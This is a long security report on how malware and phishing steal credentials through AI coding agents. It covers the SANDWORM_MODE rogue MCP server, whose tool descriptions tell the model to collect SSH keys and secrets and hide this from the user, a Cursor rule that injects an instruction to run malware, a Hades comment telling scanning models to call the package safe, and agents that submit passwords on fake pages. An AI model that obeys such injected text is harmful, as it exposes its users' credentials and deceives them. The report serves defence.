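In principle, an attacker could also have the agent ask for the credential in the chat. A malicious skill might instruct the agent to request a password "to finish the setup", and the request would appear alongside the agent's ordinary questions. The attacker would need only a way to receive the answer and enough influence over the model's text to produce the question. In TrendAI's test with GPT-4o, the agent came close to this when it passed on the attacker's request by repeatedly telling the user to install the false driver, but the password dialog came later, from the malware.

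The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, dated July 28, 2026, still requires servers to request credentials on a web page and not in a form. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) limits this rule to secrets that grant access or authorize transactions, so a server may use a form to ask for a name, username or email address.

The agent's interface must also identify the server requesting the information and let the user decline. If the request is a form, the user must be able to review the answers before sending them. If it is a web page, the interface must show the full address and get the user's consent before opening it, and must open it in a way that prevents the agent software and the model from seeing what the user types. Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard for how agents communicate with the programs that display them, has adopted the same division between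 forms and web pages.

The ban depends on the server's honesty. A server specifies whether each form field holds text, a number, a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a list. It can also specify a format for text, such as an email address or a date, but there is no format for passwords, so the interface cannot reliably distinguish a request for a password from one for a project name. The interface could block any field labelled "password", but a malicious server could call the field a "workspace phrase" and ask for the password in the accompanying message.

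Sending the user to a web page makes a different attack possible, which the specification describes with two imaginary users of a legitimate server. Alice, the attacker, starts to connect an outside account and receives a link. She sends it to Bob, who opens it and approves the connection, thinking that it is his own. The server then attaches Bob's account to Alice's session, so she never needs or learns his password. To prevent this, the server must check that the same person started the request and opened the link.

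### Why people may trust a request from an agent

People have learned to be suspicious of unexpected emails with links, but a request from an agent arrives during a task the user started, in a tool the user chose, and may mention the right project. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are You Sure?* that delegating a task changes the user's question from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?"

The same paper tested how well people notice deception by an agent. The researchers recruited 303 people online and gave each three realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. An attack had already compromised the agent in each task. In one programming task, the agent recommended a malicious Python package. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

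Only 8.6% of people noticed a problem during the attack when the only warning was a notice at the start, compared with 20% when a reminder accompanied every response and 25% when an alert interrupted the task after suspicious output. The comparison between warnings is less reliable than the overall result, because the paper lists group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 in its methods but 183, 60 and 60 in its results.

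Technical expertise did not help participants notice the malicious package. Under the weakest warning, none of the technical professionals noticed it, compared with 8.1% of the other participants. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focused on the quality of the agent's work and did not question the process behind it.

None of the tasks included a password request, and no group saw the same deception on a web page. The study is therefore evidence that people often miss deception by an agent, but not that they trust an agent more than a website. To test that, researchers would have to present the same password request through an agent and on a website, and compare how many people comply.

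### Passwords given to an agent that operates a browser

An agent that signs in to websites for its user can enter the user's credentials on a fake login page. The user may see only a report that the task is complete. The attacker needs a convincing page and a way to bring the agent to it, but doesn't need access to the user's computer.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with seven models. The researchers created 15 fictional services and gave the agents invented account details. In one part of the experiment, the user supplied a web address and told the agent to sign in. Half of the 512 cases used a genuine address, and the other half had a sign of phishing, such as a misspelled domain or a certificate warning.

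The agents submitted account details in 19.9% of phishing cases when running on Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest rate, and in 76.7% when running on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. After signing in, they also filled in follow-up pages that asked for identity and financial information, so one wrong decision could expose that information as well as a password.

These rates cover more than impostor sites, because one of the eight warning signs was an unencrypted connection to the correct domain. Submitting a password over that connection is unsafe, since someone on the network could read it, but the password still goes to the real site. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked details in 90.6% of the unencrypted cases and only 9.4% of those with a misspelled domain. The unencrypted cases made up an eighth of the phishing set but over a third of that model's leaks.

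In another part of the experiment, the agents sorted an inbox without being told to sign in anywhere. Leaks became less frequent for every model, falling to 1.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. But that model also submitted nothing in 88.3% of the legitimate cases, which accounts for much of its apparent safety.

Giving the agent the service's official domain and telling it to compare addresses worked better. This reduced GPT-5-mini's leak rate from 71.9% to 22.4% when the user had asked it to sign in, and the model also completed more of the legitimate logins. The remaining leaks show that a model can't be fully relied on to compare addresses. A password manager avoids this by checking the address in ordinary code and offering the password only on the matching site. An agent framework could do the same and keep the password out of the model's context window.

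An attack can work even if the user never mentions logging in. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied ordinary web pages and added pop-ups that made signing in seem necessary to continue. The pop-ups led agents to submit private information in an average of 86% of trials across the models. Both studies are experiments with invented data, so they show how agents behave on fake pages but not how often criminals use such pages against them.

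### One stolen login under different protections

The damage from a captured login depends on how the account's owner signs in. For example, a developer signing in to the website that hosts her company's code might use a password alone, a password with a one-time code from an app, or a passkey. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The website stores one, and the developer's device or password manager uses the other to prove her identity without revealing that key.

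| Login method | Malware records what she types | She signs in through a false page | Malware copies the session cookie after she signs in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password alone | The attacker can sign in until she changes it | The attacker can sign in until she changes it | The attacker can use her open session |
| Password and one-time code | The attacker has the password but usually needs a new code | The attacker can sign in by passing both to the real site before the code expires | The attacker can use her open session |
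| Passkey | There is no password to record | The browser will not use the passkey at the wrong address | The attacker can use her open session |

A one-time code typically lasts about 30 seconds. The GlassWorm extension sends recorded text every five seconds, so the attacker could receive a code while it is still valid. But many websites accept each code only once, and the developer has probably just used it. A false page avoids this problem because the attacker receives the code before the real site does. Malware could also capture codes sent by text message if the victim's phone forwards texts to the computer. The malware in the counterfeit OpenClaw installer watched the Mac's message database for new messages.

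A passkey protects against the fake page because the browser ties each proof of identity to the website's address. This protection is weaker if the site also accepts passwords, since an attacker can capture the password and sign in with it. A website passkey also does not protect the computer's login password, which AMOS prompts the user to enter.

The last column is the same for every method because the website issues the session cookie after the sign-in check, and a thief who has the cookie can often skip that check. The GlassWorm extension watches for the cookies that the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit sets at sign-in and sends them to the attacker.

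Some websites try to detect stolen cookies by checking whether a session has moved to a new device or network. The counterfeit OpenClaw installer can get around this check. On the attacker's command, it copies the victim's browser profile, opens it in an invisible browser on the victim's own computer and lets the attacker control that browser remotely. The session therefore still comes from the victim's usual device and network address. The website can still limit the damage by requiring the passkey again before a sensitive action, such as creating a new access token.

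Changing the password may not end these sessions. Palas advises victims to remove the malware, replace every exposed credential and sign out of all active sessions, and to reinstall the whole system if they can. Removing the malware first matters because malware that is still running can capture the new password and cookie as soon as the user signs in again.

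## How malware finds credentials after they have been entered

Malware does not have to be running when a user enters a credential, because copies of the credential usually remain afterward. Shai-Hulud is a family of worms that spreads through npm packages, and in late 2025 Shai-Hulud 2.0 stole data from developers. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding exposed credentials, analyzed the stolen data in a report that Security Boulevard (2025) republished. The data contained 33,185 different credentials in 294,842 places. Only 3,760 of the credentials still worked when GitGuardian tested them, and each of these appeared in about eight places on average. The company thinks the owners had already revoked many of the others.

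Many of the copies are in ordinary places. Programmers keep keys in environment files, usually named .env, which programs read for their settings. Browsers store passwords and cookies. The shell saves typed commands, including any keys in them, in a history file. Partly for that reason, OpenAI changed Codex's sign-in command in October 2025 so that users no longer type an API key into it.

Agents add more copies of credentials to a user's machine. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) surveys the files that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity leave behind, which include sign-in tokens, settings files that can contain API keys, prompt histories and records of whole sessions. According to OpenAI's *Authentication* page, Codex keeps its login details either in a plaintext file or in the operating system's credential store. Any program running in the user's account can normally open the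 plaintext file.

### One API key pasted into a chat

Suppose a developer pastes a mapping service's API key into the Claude Code chat so that it can connect her project to the service. Claude Code sends the message to the model and writes it to a transcript on her disk and to a separate prompt history. Anthropic warns that only file permissions protect the plaintext transcripts.

The agent then saves the key in the project's .env file and runs the program. If the program prints the key in an error message, the transcript gets another copy. The agent might also write the key into a test script or its notes for later sessions.

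| Copy | How it gets there | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | The developer pastes the key, or a tool reads or prints it | Claude Code's purge command, or automatic deletion after 30 days by default |
| Prompt history | She sends the message | The purge command |
| Agent memory | The agent saves the key in its notes | The purge command; automatic deletion skips these notes |
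| Temporary script | The agent writes the key into a test | Automatic deletion along with the transcript; the purge command skips it |
| The project's .env file | The agent stores the key for the program to use | She has to remove it herself |
| Shell history | She types the key in a terminal command | She has to remove it herself |
| Anthropic's servers | Claude Code sends the conversation to the model | Anthropic deletes it after a set period |

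Anthropic's *Data usage* page gives a standard of 30 days for the last period, but five years for people on consumer plans who let the company train models on their data. The 30-day limit on local transcripts doesn't cover those from the Claude desktop app, which Claude Code keeps indefinitely unless the user or her employer sets a limit. Willison (2025), a programmer with 379 megabytes of Claude Code transcripts, objected to the automatic deletion and published a setting that delays it for 274 years. He finds old sessions useful, but a thief who copied such an archive would get every key recorded in it.

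Copies can also leave the machine. If the developer accidentally publishes the .env file with her code, anyone can read the key. The software company Docker cites a GitGuardian count of about 28.65 million new credentials in public code on GitHub in 2025, up 34% from the year before.

Deleting the message therefore removes only some of the copies. Claude Code's purge command deletes a project's transcripts, memory and matching prompt history, but not the .env file. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. A deleted Codex chat disappears from the user's view immediately, but OpenAI can take up to 30 days to remove it from its systems, or longer for security or legal reasons.

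Replacing the key is much more effective. The developer creates a new key on the mapping service's website and revokes the old one, which would otherwise stay valid. Every copy of the old key then stops working, including any that a thief already has. If malware may still be on the machine, it is safer to remove it before revoking the key, because Deepwatch found that one Shai-Hulud variant can run a destructive routine if the victim revokes stolen keys first.

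Revoking the key doesn't undo what the thief has already done with it or make the rest of the transcript private. If the developer pastes the new key into the chat, she creates the same set of copies again.

### Searching 469 known locations

Malware can collect these copies by checking a list of places where programs usually keep credentials. In September 2026, The Hacker News reported in *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations* that one variant of the worm checks 469 places, up from 189 in earlier versions.

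GitGuardian (2026) got this figure by counting the file locations written into the malware for each operating system. It analysed the variant in early August, after the variant had infected the npm package keyv.

| Operating system | Earlier version | August 2026 variant |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 89 | 290 |
| macOS | 88 | 129 |
| Windows | 12 | 50 |
| Total | 189 | 469 |

No single computer has 469 locations for the malware to search. The list for Macs has 129, and many of those will be empty because the owner does not use the programs. The total also counts some programs more than once, because the Linux list already covered most of the places added for macOS and Windows. The count measures how thoroughly the attackers prepared their search and does not indicate how many credentials they stole.

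On Linux, earlier versions of the malware searched only the current user's home folder, while the new one tries to use administrator rights to search every user's files. The attackers also added locations used by AI agents to the search, including Cursor, OpenClaw, Codex, OpenCode, Gemini and Hermes. Separate parts of the malware collect credentials from cloud services and from the machines companies use to build software.

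A search like this is fast, and the attackers can work out later which credentials are valuable. A victim usually can't tell which ones the attackers will use. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) therefore advises organisations to treat credentials on affected systems as potentially compromised. But a search that follows a fixed list misses a key in an unusual place, such as a text file on the desktop.

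### Stolen memories and transcripts

Agent files can be useful to an attacker even if they contain no working key. Kramer points out that transcripts may reveal the names of internal systems, how a company deploys its software and what the user plans to do next. Settings files show which folders the agent trusts and whether it asks before running commands. With that information, an attacker who already has some access to the machine can look for an agent with broader permissions.

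Meller (2026), in *It's incredible. It's terrifying. It's OpenClaw*, makes a similar argument about personal assistants. OpenClaw keeps its memory in plaintext files in predictable places, and those files may describe the owner's work, colleagues and writing style. Meller argues that a thief with both these files and the owner's tokens could write convincing phishing messages, blackmail the owner or impersonate them. Meller works for 1Password, which sells a password manager and proposes it as part of the solution. The argument is still plausible, because a thief may learn from the memory files what a token opens and whom the owner trusts, which the token alone would not reveal.

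There is much less evidence of this happening. Hudson Rock's *ClawdBot* (2026), which uses an earlier name for OpenClaw, predicted in January that infostealers would start to target the agent's files. It included a sample memory file containing a company's VPN password, which Hudson Rock had written as an illustration. Hudson Rock reprinted the sample on February 6 in *AI Agents’ Most Downloaded Skill Is Discovered to Be an Infostealer* (2026), this time without calling it a reconstruction, so readers could easily mistake it for stolen data.

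Later that month, Hudson Rock reported a real infection in which an infostealer had copied one victim's OpenClaw folder, including the main configuration file, the private key that identified the device, SOUL.md and several memory files. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a version of Vidar, an infostealer on sale since 2018. The malware had no component for OpenClaw and took the files during a general search for sensitive file types and folder names.

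The configuration file contained a token for the OpenClaw Gateway. An attacker could use it to control the agent from outside only if the victim had opened the Gateway to outside connections, which an ordinary installation does not do. Hudson Rock thinks the memory files probably contained daily logs, private messages and calendar events, but does not report that anyone used them. The case confirms that this theft happens, but it involved only one machine. Hudson Rock expected criminals to add dedicated components for agent files, and the August variant of Shai-Hulud moved toward this by including a list of agent locations.

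The other case that people often cite involved different data. In *From magic to malware*, Meller (2026) found that the most downloaded skill on ClawHub at the time, a tool for using Twitter, led users to a Mac infostealer. Meller says such malware takes browser sessions, saved passwords, developer tokens and cloud credentials, among other things, but does not report any stolen agent memories. Hudson Rock's February 6 article cited this case as an example of stolen agent memories, and wrongly called the skill a VS Code extension.

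### Getting the agent to read the files

An attacker can also have the agent look for the credentials. Docker describes an attack in which malware started the coding agent already installed on a developer's machine, with its permission prompts turned off. The agent searched for useful files, and the malware copied them. The attacker instructed the agent not to request administrator rights, since a password prompt could have alerted the developer.

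An agent can search more flexibly than a fixed list allows, for example by following a reference from one file to another or recognizing a key in a document with an unhelpful name. But it is less reliable, because the model may refuse or the user may notice an odd request.

SANDWORM_MODE, malware that appeared on npm in February 2026, searched for most credentials itself and also tried to make the victim's coding assistant collect some. *SANDWORM_MODE*, the original report by the security company Socket, describes 19 malicious packages from two npm accounts. Most had names that a developer might type or choose by mistake, such as "suport-color" instead of the popular package supports-color. Three imitated Claude Code and one imitated OpenClaw.

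The fake supports-color package still detected whether a terminal can display colours, as the real one does. When a program loaded the package, hidden code also searched for npm and GitHub tokens, other secrets in the environment variables, and cryptocurrency keys. It sent the cryptocurrency keys to the attackers immediately.

On a developer's computer, the malware then waited 48 to 96 hours before starting its second stage, with a different delay for each machine. In *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for the security company Endor Labs, Raj (2026) explains that automated malware tests usually run a program for only 30 to 120 seconds. A test that short would have missed the second stage. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) adds that a company may no longer have its record of the installation when the suspicious activity begins. The malware did not wait on servers that build and test software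 automatically, because many of them exist only briefly.

The second stage searched more widely, including in notes, messages and clipboard histories. It also tried the command-line versions of the password managers Bitwarden, 1Password and LastPass. These encrypt their contents, but if a developer leaves one unlocked while working, other programs can request passwords from it without the master password. Socket found that the malware searched the password managers for 13 terms related to cryptocurrency. Raj also lists cloud keys and GitHub tokens as targets, but Socket's account seems more likely because the setting Raj cites for the search terms belongs to the cryptocurrency part of the malware's configuration.

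Another part of the code collected API keys for nine language model providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Groq, Together, Fireworks, Replicate, Mistral and Cohere. It took the keys from environment variables and .env files and checked that each had the right format, which doesn't show whether a key still works.

### The rogue MCP server

The second stage created an MCP server in a hidden folder with a name that sounded like an ordinary developer tool. It then added the server to the configuration files of any coding assistants it found, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf. The new entry looked like one the user could have made.

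The server offered three tools, supposedly for indexing a project, checking code and scanning its dependencies. A model reads the descriptions of its tools to decide which one to use. The attackers used these descriptions to tell the model to gather SSH keys (used by developers to log in to remote machines and code repositories), cloud credentials, npm tokens and .env files before using the tool. They presented this as a technical requirement and told the model not to mention it to the user. The model was supposed to send everything it found to the server in an ordinary tool request.

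The malware was already running with the user's permissions, so it did not need an assistant to open these files. The rogue server was useful mainly because it could remain in the assistant's configuration after a developer found and deleted the npm package. It might then collect credentials that the developer added later.

But this part of the attack seems to have been unfinished. Raj found that the server saved the credentials to a file on the victim's machine, and found no code that sent the file to the attackers. Socket describes the file as a store for later theft. The attackers might have planned to collect it with a later version. In the version both companies analysed, an assistant that followed all the instructions would only have created one more copy of the credentials on the victim's disk. Neither company reports how often assistants followed the instructions.

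The malware had other ways to send out the credentials it found by itself. Socket describes a direct upload to the attackers' server. If that failed, the malware could use a stolen token to put the data in a new private GitHub repository, or hide the data in domain name lookups.

### Three ways to spread

SANDWORM_MODE's authors also designed it to copy itself with the credentials it stole. It had three ways of doing this:

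- **npm tokens.** The malware listed the packages that the victim maintained and added itself to new versions of them. It gave priority to packages with many downloads, especially if the owner had not updated them for years. It could not publish if npm required a second authentication factor.
- **GitHub tokens.** It added a malicious package to the victim's code projects as a dependency, so that anyone who installed the project would also install the malware. If it could not change the main version of a project directly, it proposed the change under a routine title and tried to approve it automatically. It also added an automated job that stole the project's own secrets.
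- **SSH access.** If none of its proposed changes had been accepted, the malware tried to change projects using an SSH key that the developer had already unlocked.

The malware also changed the settings of Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to their code. Each project the developer later created or downloaded included commands that ran when the developer saved or uploaded work. One command put the malicious package back if someone had removed it.

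### Evidence of victims

Socket and Raj base most of their descriptions on reading the code, which shows what the malware could have done. Neither says how many victims there were. All 19 packages in Socket's list came from the attackers' two accounts. Neither Socket nor Raj names a legitimate package that the malware went on to infect, so there is no public evidence that it ever spread by itself through npm.

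Raj nevertheless calls the campaign operational and writes of "active exploitation". The packages were on the public registry, where anyone could install them. Socket also treats them as a real danger, but concludes that the malware was a "pre-release build". The malware's configuration included a local test registry, and two features were switched off. One would have used a language model on the victim's computer to rewrite the malware's code and make it harder to recognize. The other would have erased the victim's files if the malware could neither spread nor send out data. CrowdStrike describes the erasing feature as if it were active, but Socket and Raj found it disabled.

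The attackers had little time to find victims. They created their GitHub account on February 17, and npm had removed all of the packages by the time Raj's analysis appeared on February 23. According to Raj, Endor Labs' scanner flagged the packages within two to five minutes of publication. Some developers may have installed a package before npm removed it, and on those machines the first theft would have happened almost immediately.

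The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were none, because the malware's activity looked much like ordinary development work. Coding assistants also start programs, edit configuration files and read credentials, and build servers publish packages all day. CrowdStrike used an imitation of the malware to study 14 of its behaviours. Only nine produced a usable signal, and only two were distinctive enough for an alert to customers.

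## How worms spread through packages and agent configuration files

Unlike SANDWORM_MODE, the Shai-Hulud worms are known to have spread by themselves. In late April 2026, one of them got into Lightning, a Python package for training AI models with about 2.1 million downloads a week. Infected versions of intercom-client, an npm package from the software company Intercom, appeared soon after. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *TeamPCP Weekly Analysis* (2026), the security company OX Security traced those versions to a local installation of Lightning.

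The worm spreads with the tokens it steals. Many developers have one token for publishing packages and another for changing code on GitHub, where a project's files and the record of changes to them form a repository. Each infection follows the same steps:

1. **The malware runs.** A developer installs or uses an infected package, or opens an infected project.
2. **It steals tokens.** The most useful ones give access to npm, PyPI and GitHub.
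3. **It lists what the tokens can change.** The registry returns the packages that the victim maintains, and GitHub returns the repositories that the victim can edit.
4. **It adds itself.** It publishes infected versions of the packages and commits (saves as a recorded change) malicious files to the repositories.
5. **Another person starts it.** Someone installs the new version of a package or opens one of the projects, and the worm continues with that person's tokens.

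The original Shai-Hulud worms of September and November 2025 spread through packages. On April 29, 2026, a version called Mini Shai-Hulud also began writing hooks for coding tools into every repository it could reach (Likhith, 2026, *A Mini Shai-Hulud Has Appeared*).

### Hades

In June 2026, the security company StepSecurity found a worm in ensmallen, a Python package for machine learning on networks, and in several packages for biology research. StepSecurity (2026) named the campaign Hades and identified the worm as a new version of Miasma.

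Earlier versions ran when a developer installed an infected package. Hades could run later, when a program first loaded the package. Phoenix Security's *Miasma Worm Reaches Microsoft Azure and PyPI* describes another variant that ran whenever Python started, including when a developer ran a test or installed something else.

The first piece of code downloaded Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, and used it to run the main malware. Bun let the worm run on machines without Node.js, the usual program for this purpose. Likhith, who analysed the April version, also thinks Bun helped the attackers avoid security tools that watch for new Node.js processes during installation.

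The attackers expected language models to inspect the file too, so they put a comment at the top with instructions for any model to ignore the scrambled code below and report the package as safe. According to Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, the security company Socket found another comment that seemed designed to make a cautious model refuse to analyse the file. StepSecurity does not name any scanner that the comment fooled.

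Hades was especially dangerous on build servers, which test code and publish new versions automatically. GitHub's build service masks passwords and keys in its logs, but the program that runs each job has the real values in memory. Earlier versions of the worm could read that memory only on Linux, while Hades could also read it on macOS and Windows.

On some build servers, the worm did not need to find a publishing token. npm and PyPI let a project register its build process as a trusted publisher, which then receives a short-lived token for each release. Malware running inside that process can also request a token and obtain a genuine signed record of the package's origin. A developer who checked this record would find nothing wrong, because the infected package did come from the project's own build server.

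Hades could also spread over SSH. It read the victim's list of remote computers and tried to log in to each with keys that needed no password. If a login succeeded, it copied itself to that computer, ran there and deleted the temporary files. It also searched the victim's folders for the configuration files of 14 AI tools, including Claude, Codex, Gemini and Copilot, and added hooks or written instructions that would start the malware again.

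Hades installed a program that checked the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds for up to 72 hours. If GitHub rejected the token, the program deleted the user's files. StepSecurity thinks the attackers wanted to discourage victims from revoking tokens immediately.

StepSecurity lists seven packages. The Hacker News (2026) reports 19 packages and 37 infected files, and Orca Security (2026) lists some packages that StepSecurity does not, such as pantheon-agents. These figures count infected uploads, not the people who ran them.

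It is also not certain which features each copy had. Fogel, who works for Pillar Security, a company that sells tools for monitoring coding agents, examined a related sample by reading its code without running it. Its internal structure differed from that of StepSecurity's sample. The attackers may have used two versions at once, in which case a feature of one may be missing from the other.

### Why the hook outlasts the package

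Suppose a developer installs an infected package on Monday and the registry removes it on Tuesday. By then the worm has used her GitHub token to change ten of her company's projects. On Friday, a colleague who has never installed the package downloads the latest version of one project and opens it in his editor. The malware runs from a file in the project folder, so removing the package from the registry doesn't stop it.

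This happened to repositories belonging to the developer Ionut-Cristian Florescu, whose projects include mantine-datatable, a component for displaying tables on web pages. Fogel reports that Miasma made the same commit in five of his repositories within 49 seconds. The commit touched six files. One contained the malware, several megabytes on a single line, and the other five were ordinary configuration files that would start it from different tools.

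Hive Security (2026) therefore treats infected configuration as a separate problem from infected packages. Deleting the package or updating it to a clean version does not change the configuration. Someone has to find and remove the added files in each repository.

Mini Shai-Hulud wrote its files into as many as 50 branches per repository. Branches are parallel versions of a project that developers often use for unfinished work. If the owner cleans only the main branch, merging another branch later can bring the malicious files back. Anyone who has already downloaded an infected copy also keeps the malicious files until they update or delete it.

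The worm can also spread between projects on one computer without using GitHub. *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* (Carlsen-Phelan, 2026) describes a May version that searched the disk for other projects with Claude Code or VS Code settings and added the same hooks to them. The worm could spread this way from a developer's hobby project to her employer's code.

### Direct commands and written rules

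Most of the malicious files in Florescu's repositories contained a command that a tool would run automatically, but the file for Cursor contained only a sentence telling the model to run the malware.

| File | Tool | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code | A session starts or resumes | Claude Code runs the command |
| `.gemini/settings.json` | Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal | A session starts | Gemini CLI runs the command |
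| `.vscode/tasks.json` | VS Code | The developer opens the folder | VS Code runs the command |
| `package.json` | npm | The developer runs the project's tests | npm runs the command |
| `.cursor/rules/setup.mdc` | Cursor | The agent works in the project | The model reads an instruction to run the malware |

The Claude Code hook runs before the developer asks for anything. Fogel notes that it also runs when someone resumes or clears a session, and when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. One infected project can therefore start the malware many times a day, and a more careful model would not prevent this.

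The Cursor rule works by prompt injection. Its author presented the malware as a required setup step and marked the rule as relevant to every file in the project. Like the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, it works only if the model follows it and the agent's settings allow the command. Fogel also puts the attacks on Windsurf, Copilot and Aider in this group, but gives no success rates for them.

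Ordinary software can find and block a session-start hook because the hook has a fixed format and location. A malicious written rule is harder to detect because it can use any wording, and legitimate rules also tell agents to run setup scripts. For written rules, limiting which commands the agent can run without approval is more reliable than trying to recognize every malicious sentence.

An attacker can also use a hook to both run a command and insert instructions for the model, because Claude Code adds the output of a session-start hook to the model's context window. Fogel considers the inserted instructions less reliable than the command itself. Claude Code labels the added text, and the model may report a suspicious instruction to the user instead of following it.

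### Trust prompts and colleagues' repositories

Claude Code's trust dialog should stop these commands in an unfamiliar project. VS Code never runs automatic tasks in a folder the user has not trusted, and in a trusted folder it asks once whether to allow them, according to WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026).

A developer who opens a stranger's project for the first time should get a warning, which some descriptions of these attacks leave out. Carlsen-Phelan, for example, writes that session-start hooks produce "no prompt", which is true once the user has trusted the folder.

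The warning is much less useful when the project belongs to her own team. VS Code asks whether she trusts the authors, and she does. She doesn't know that the worm has stolen one author's token and used it to add a file, and that author may not know either. Fogel points out that her decision is reasonable given what she can see, although developers also tend to click through the dialog for internal projects out of habit.

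The trust prompt may also appear before the malicious hook does. A developer might have accepted the prompt in March, when the project was clean, and then received the hook in June with an ordinary update. The blog post *Miasma Worm* (2026) reports that Claude Code did not warn users again when the hooks in a trusted project changed.

A developer could look through recent changes before opening a project, but the attackers disguised theirs. In one Microsoft repository, they dated the commit to March 2020, six years before they made it, so it would look like old work. They described it as a change to the program's code, although it altered none. They also included a standard marker that makes the build server skip its automatic tests.

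In other repositories, they set the commit author's name to "claude" or "github-actions" so that the commits would look like the automated changes many teams receive every day. The name "claude" is not evidence that Claude wrote or uploaded the malware, because anyone can set the author name on a commit. By default, Claude Code lists the developer as the author and Claude only as a co-author.

GitHub's "verified" badge doesn't prove that the listed author made a commit. WorkOS describes a malicious commit from August that had the badge and appeared to come from GitHub's automation account. GitHub signs changes made through its website or API, but the person making the change can supply any author name. The repository's developer had signed every earlier commit. Most of the attacker's commits were unsigned, but the one that added the hooks was among the most legitimate-looking.

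Build servers are even more exposed, because nobody is present to answer a trust prompt. Fogel notes that teams routinely turn off these prompts on build servers, which often hold more valuable credentials than a developer's laptop.

### The 73 Microsoft repositories

On June 5, 2026, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories in 105 seconds, which suggests that an automated system did it. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* lists all 73, including 49 in the main organization for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

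*Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) documents a malicious commit in durabletask, one of the 73 repositories. The commit added the malware and the configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code. Attackers had already published three infected versions of the durabletask Python package on May 19, and Kurmi reports that they used the same contributor's account again in June.

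So 73 repositories were disabled, but it is not clear how many were infected. The Hacker News (2026) nevertheless writes that the incident led to 73 projects "being compromised", and Fogel writes that the worm "reached" 73 repositories. Neither documents a malicious commit in the other 72. The worm tries to change every repository it can edit with a token, so it may have infected more. But the disabled repositories include documentation for Windows drivers and software for network equipment, and OpenSourceMalware thinks GitHub chose which repositories to disable by owner.

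OpenSourceMalware called the link to Miasma circumstantial, but it wrote its report before anyone had publicly examined the repositories' contents. Kurmi's analysis of the commit makes the link much stronger. *GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware* reports that the security engineer Adnan Khan also connected the incident to Miasma.

Microsoft has said little about the extent of the infection. It confirmed that it had removed some repositories while investigating "potential malicious content" and had notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded something from them. According to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026), Microsoft later said it had restored the repositories. Expert Insights also reported that Microsoft's researchers had published an analysis of Miasma on June 2, three days before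 the attack. The software company Cloudsmith suggested that Microsoft had never fully replaced the credentials stolen in May.

Disabling the repositories also caused problems for people who never had the malware. One repository contained a program that other companies use to release their software on Azure automatically, and those releases stopped working when GitHub disabled the repository. A Microsoft employee first suggested a policy violation as the cause, then twelve minutes later blamed "an internal management issue".

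Fogel tried to measure the theft more directly by counting uploads of stolen data. Pillar found about 55 repositories on two GitHub accounts, with roughly 88 encrypted files of credentials. Both accounts disappeared during the investigation, so the real totals were probably higher. The number of victims can't be worked out from the number of files, because one machine could produce several. Likhith found that the April version sent data in batches of about 100 kilobytes.

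It is also hard to tell how many people were infected by opening a project. Fogel and Carlsen-Phelan describe hooks in real repositories, but neither identifies a developer whose machine was infected that way. The worm's spread from Lightning to intercom-client, which happened through a package, is better evidence of a complete infection cycle.

### From Mini Shai-Hulud to Tensorlake

Many companies attribute Mini Shai-Hulud to a criminal group called TeamPCP. In May, the group published the worm's source code, so later attacks with similar code may come from other people. StepSecurity uses the name "Hades" for the June attack on Python packages, while Fogel also uses it for the Miasma infections of repositories just before it.

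The AntV attack of May 19 began with one stolen npm account that controlled a large family of charting packages. Eight days earlier, attackers had infected packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026) reports that one of these packages has more than 12 million weekly downloads.

| Date in 2026 | Attack | Reported scale | Source |
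|---|---|---|---|
| April 29–30 | Mini Shai-Hulud in packages from SAP, Lightning and Intercom | About 1,800 GitHub repositories that the worm created with stolen credentials | SANS Internet Storm Center |
| May 11 | Mini Shai-Hulud in TanStack | 84 malicious versions of 42 packages | Infosecurity Magazine |
| May 19 | Mini Shai-Hulud in AntV | 639 malicious versions of 323 packages | Hive Security |
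| June 1 | Miasma in Red Hat's npm packages | 32 packages | OpenSourceMalware |
| June 5 | Miasma in Microsoft's repositories | One documented malicious commit, 73 repositories disabled | Kurmi, OpenSourceMalware |
| June 7–8 | Hades in Python packages | 37 infected files from 19 packages | The Hacker News |
| August 4 | A Shai-Hulud variant in keyv and many other npm packages | Between 428 and 444 packages, depending on who counted | WorkOS |
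| October 7–8 | A Shai-Hulud variant in Tensorlake | One malicious version of one package | The Hacker News |

Security companies have described several of these attacks as the first to use coding agents' configuration. Since late 2025, campaigns linked to North Korea have used VS Code tasks that run when a folder opens, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Mini Shai-Hulud Weaponizes Tasks.JSON Files*. SANDWORM_MODE, which used a rogue MCP server, followed in February 2026. Mini Shai-Hulud combined the VS Code task with a Claude Code hook on April 29.

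#### The August wave

On August 4, someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a package that programs use to store small pieces of data. SafeDep, a company that checks software packages, found malicious versions under 444 package names. A worm had published them in less than four hours.

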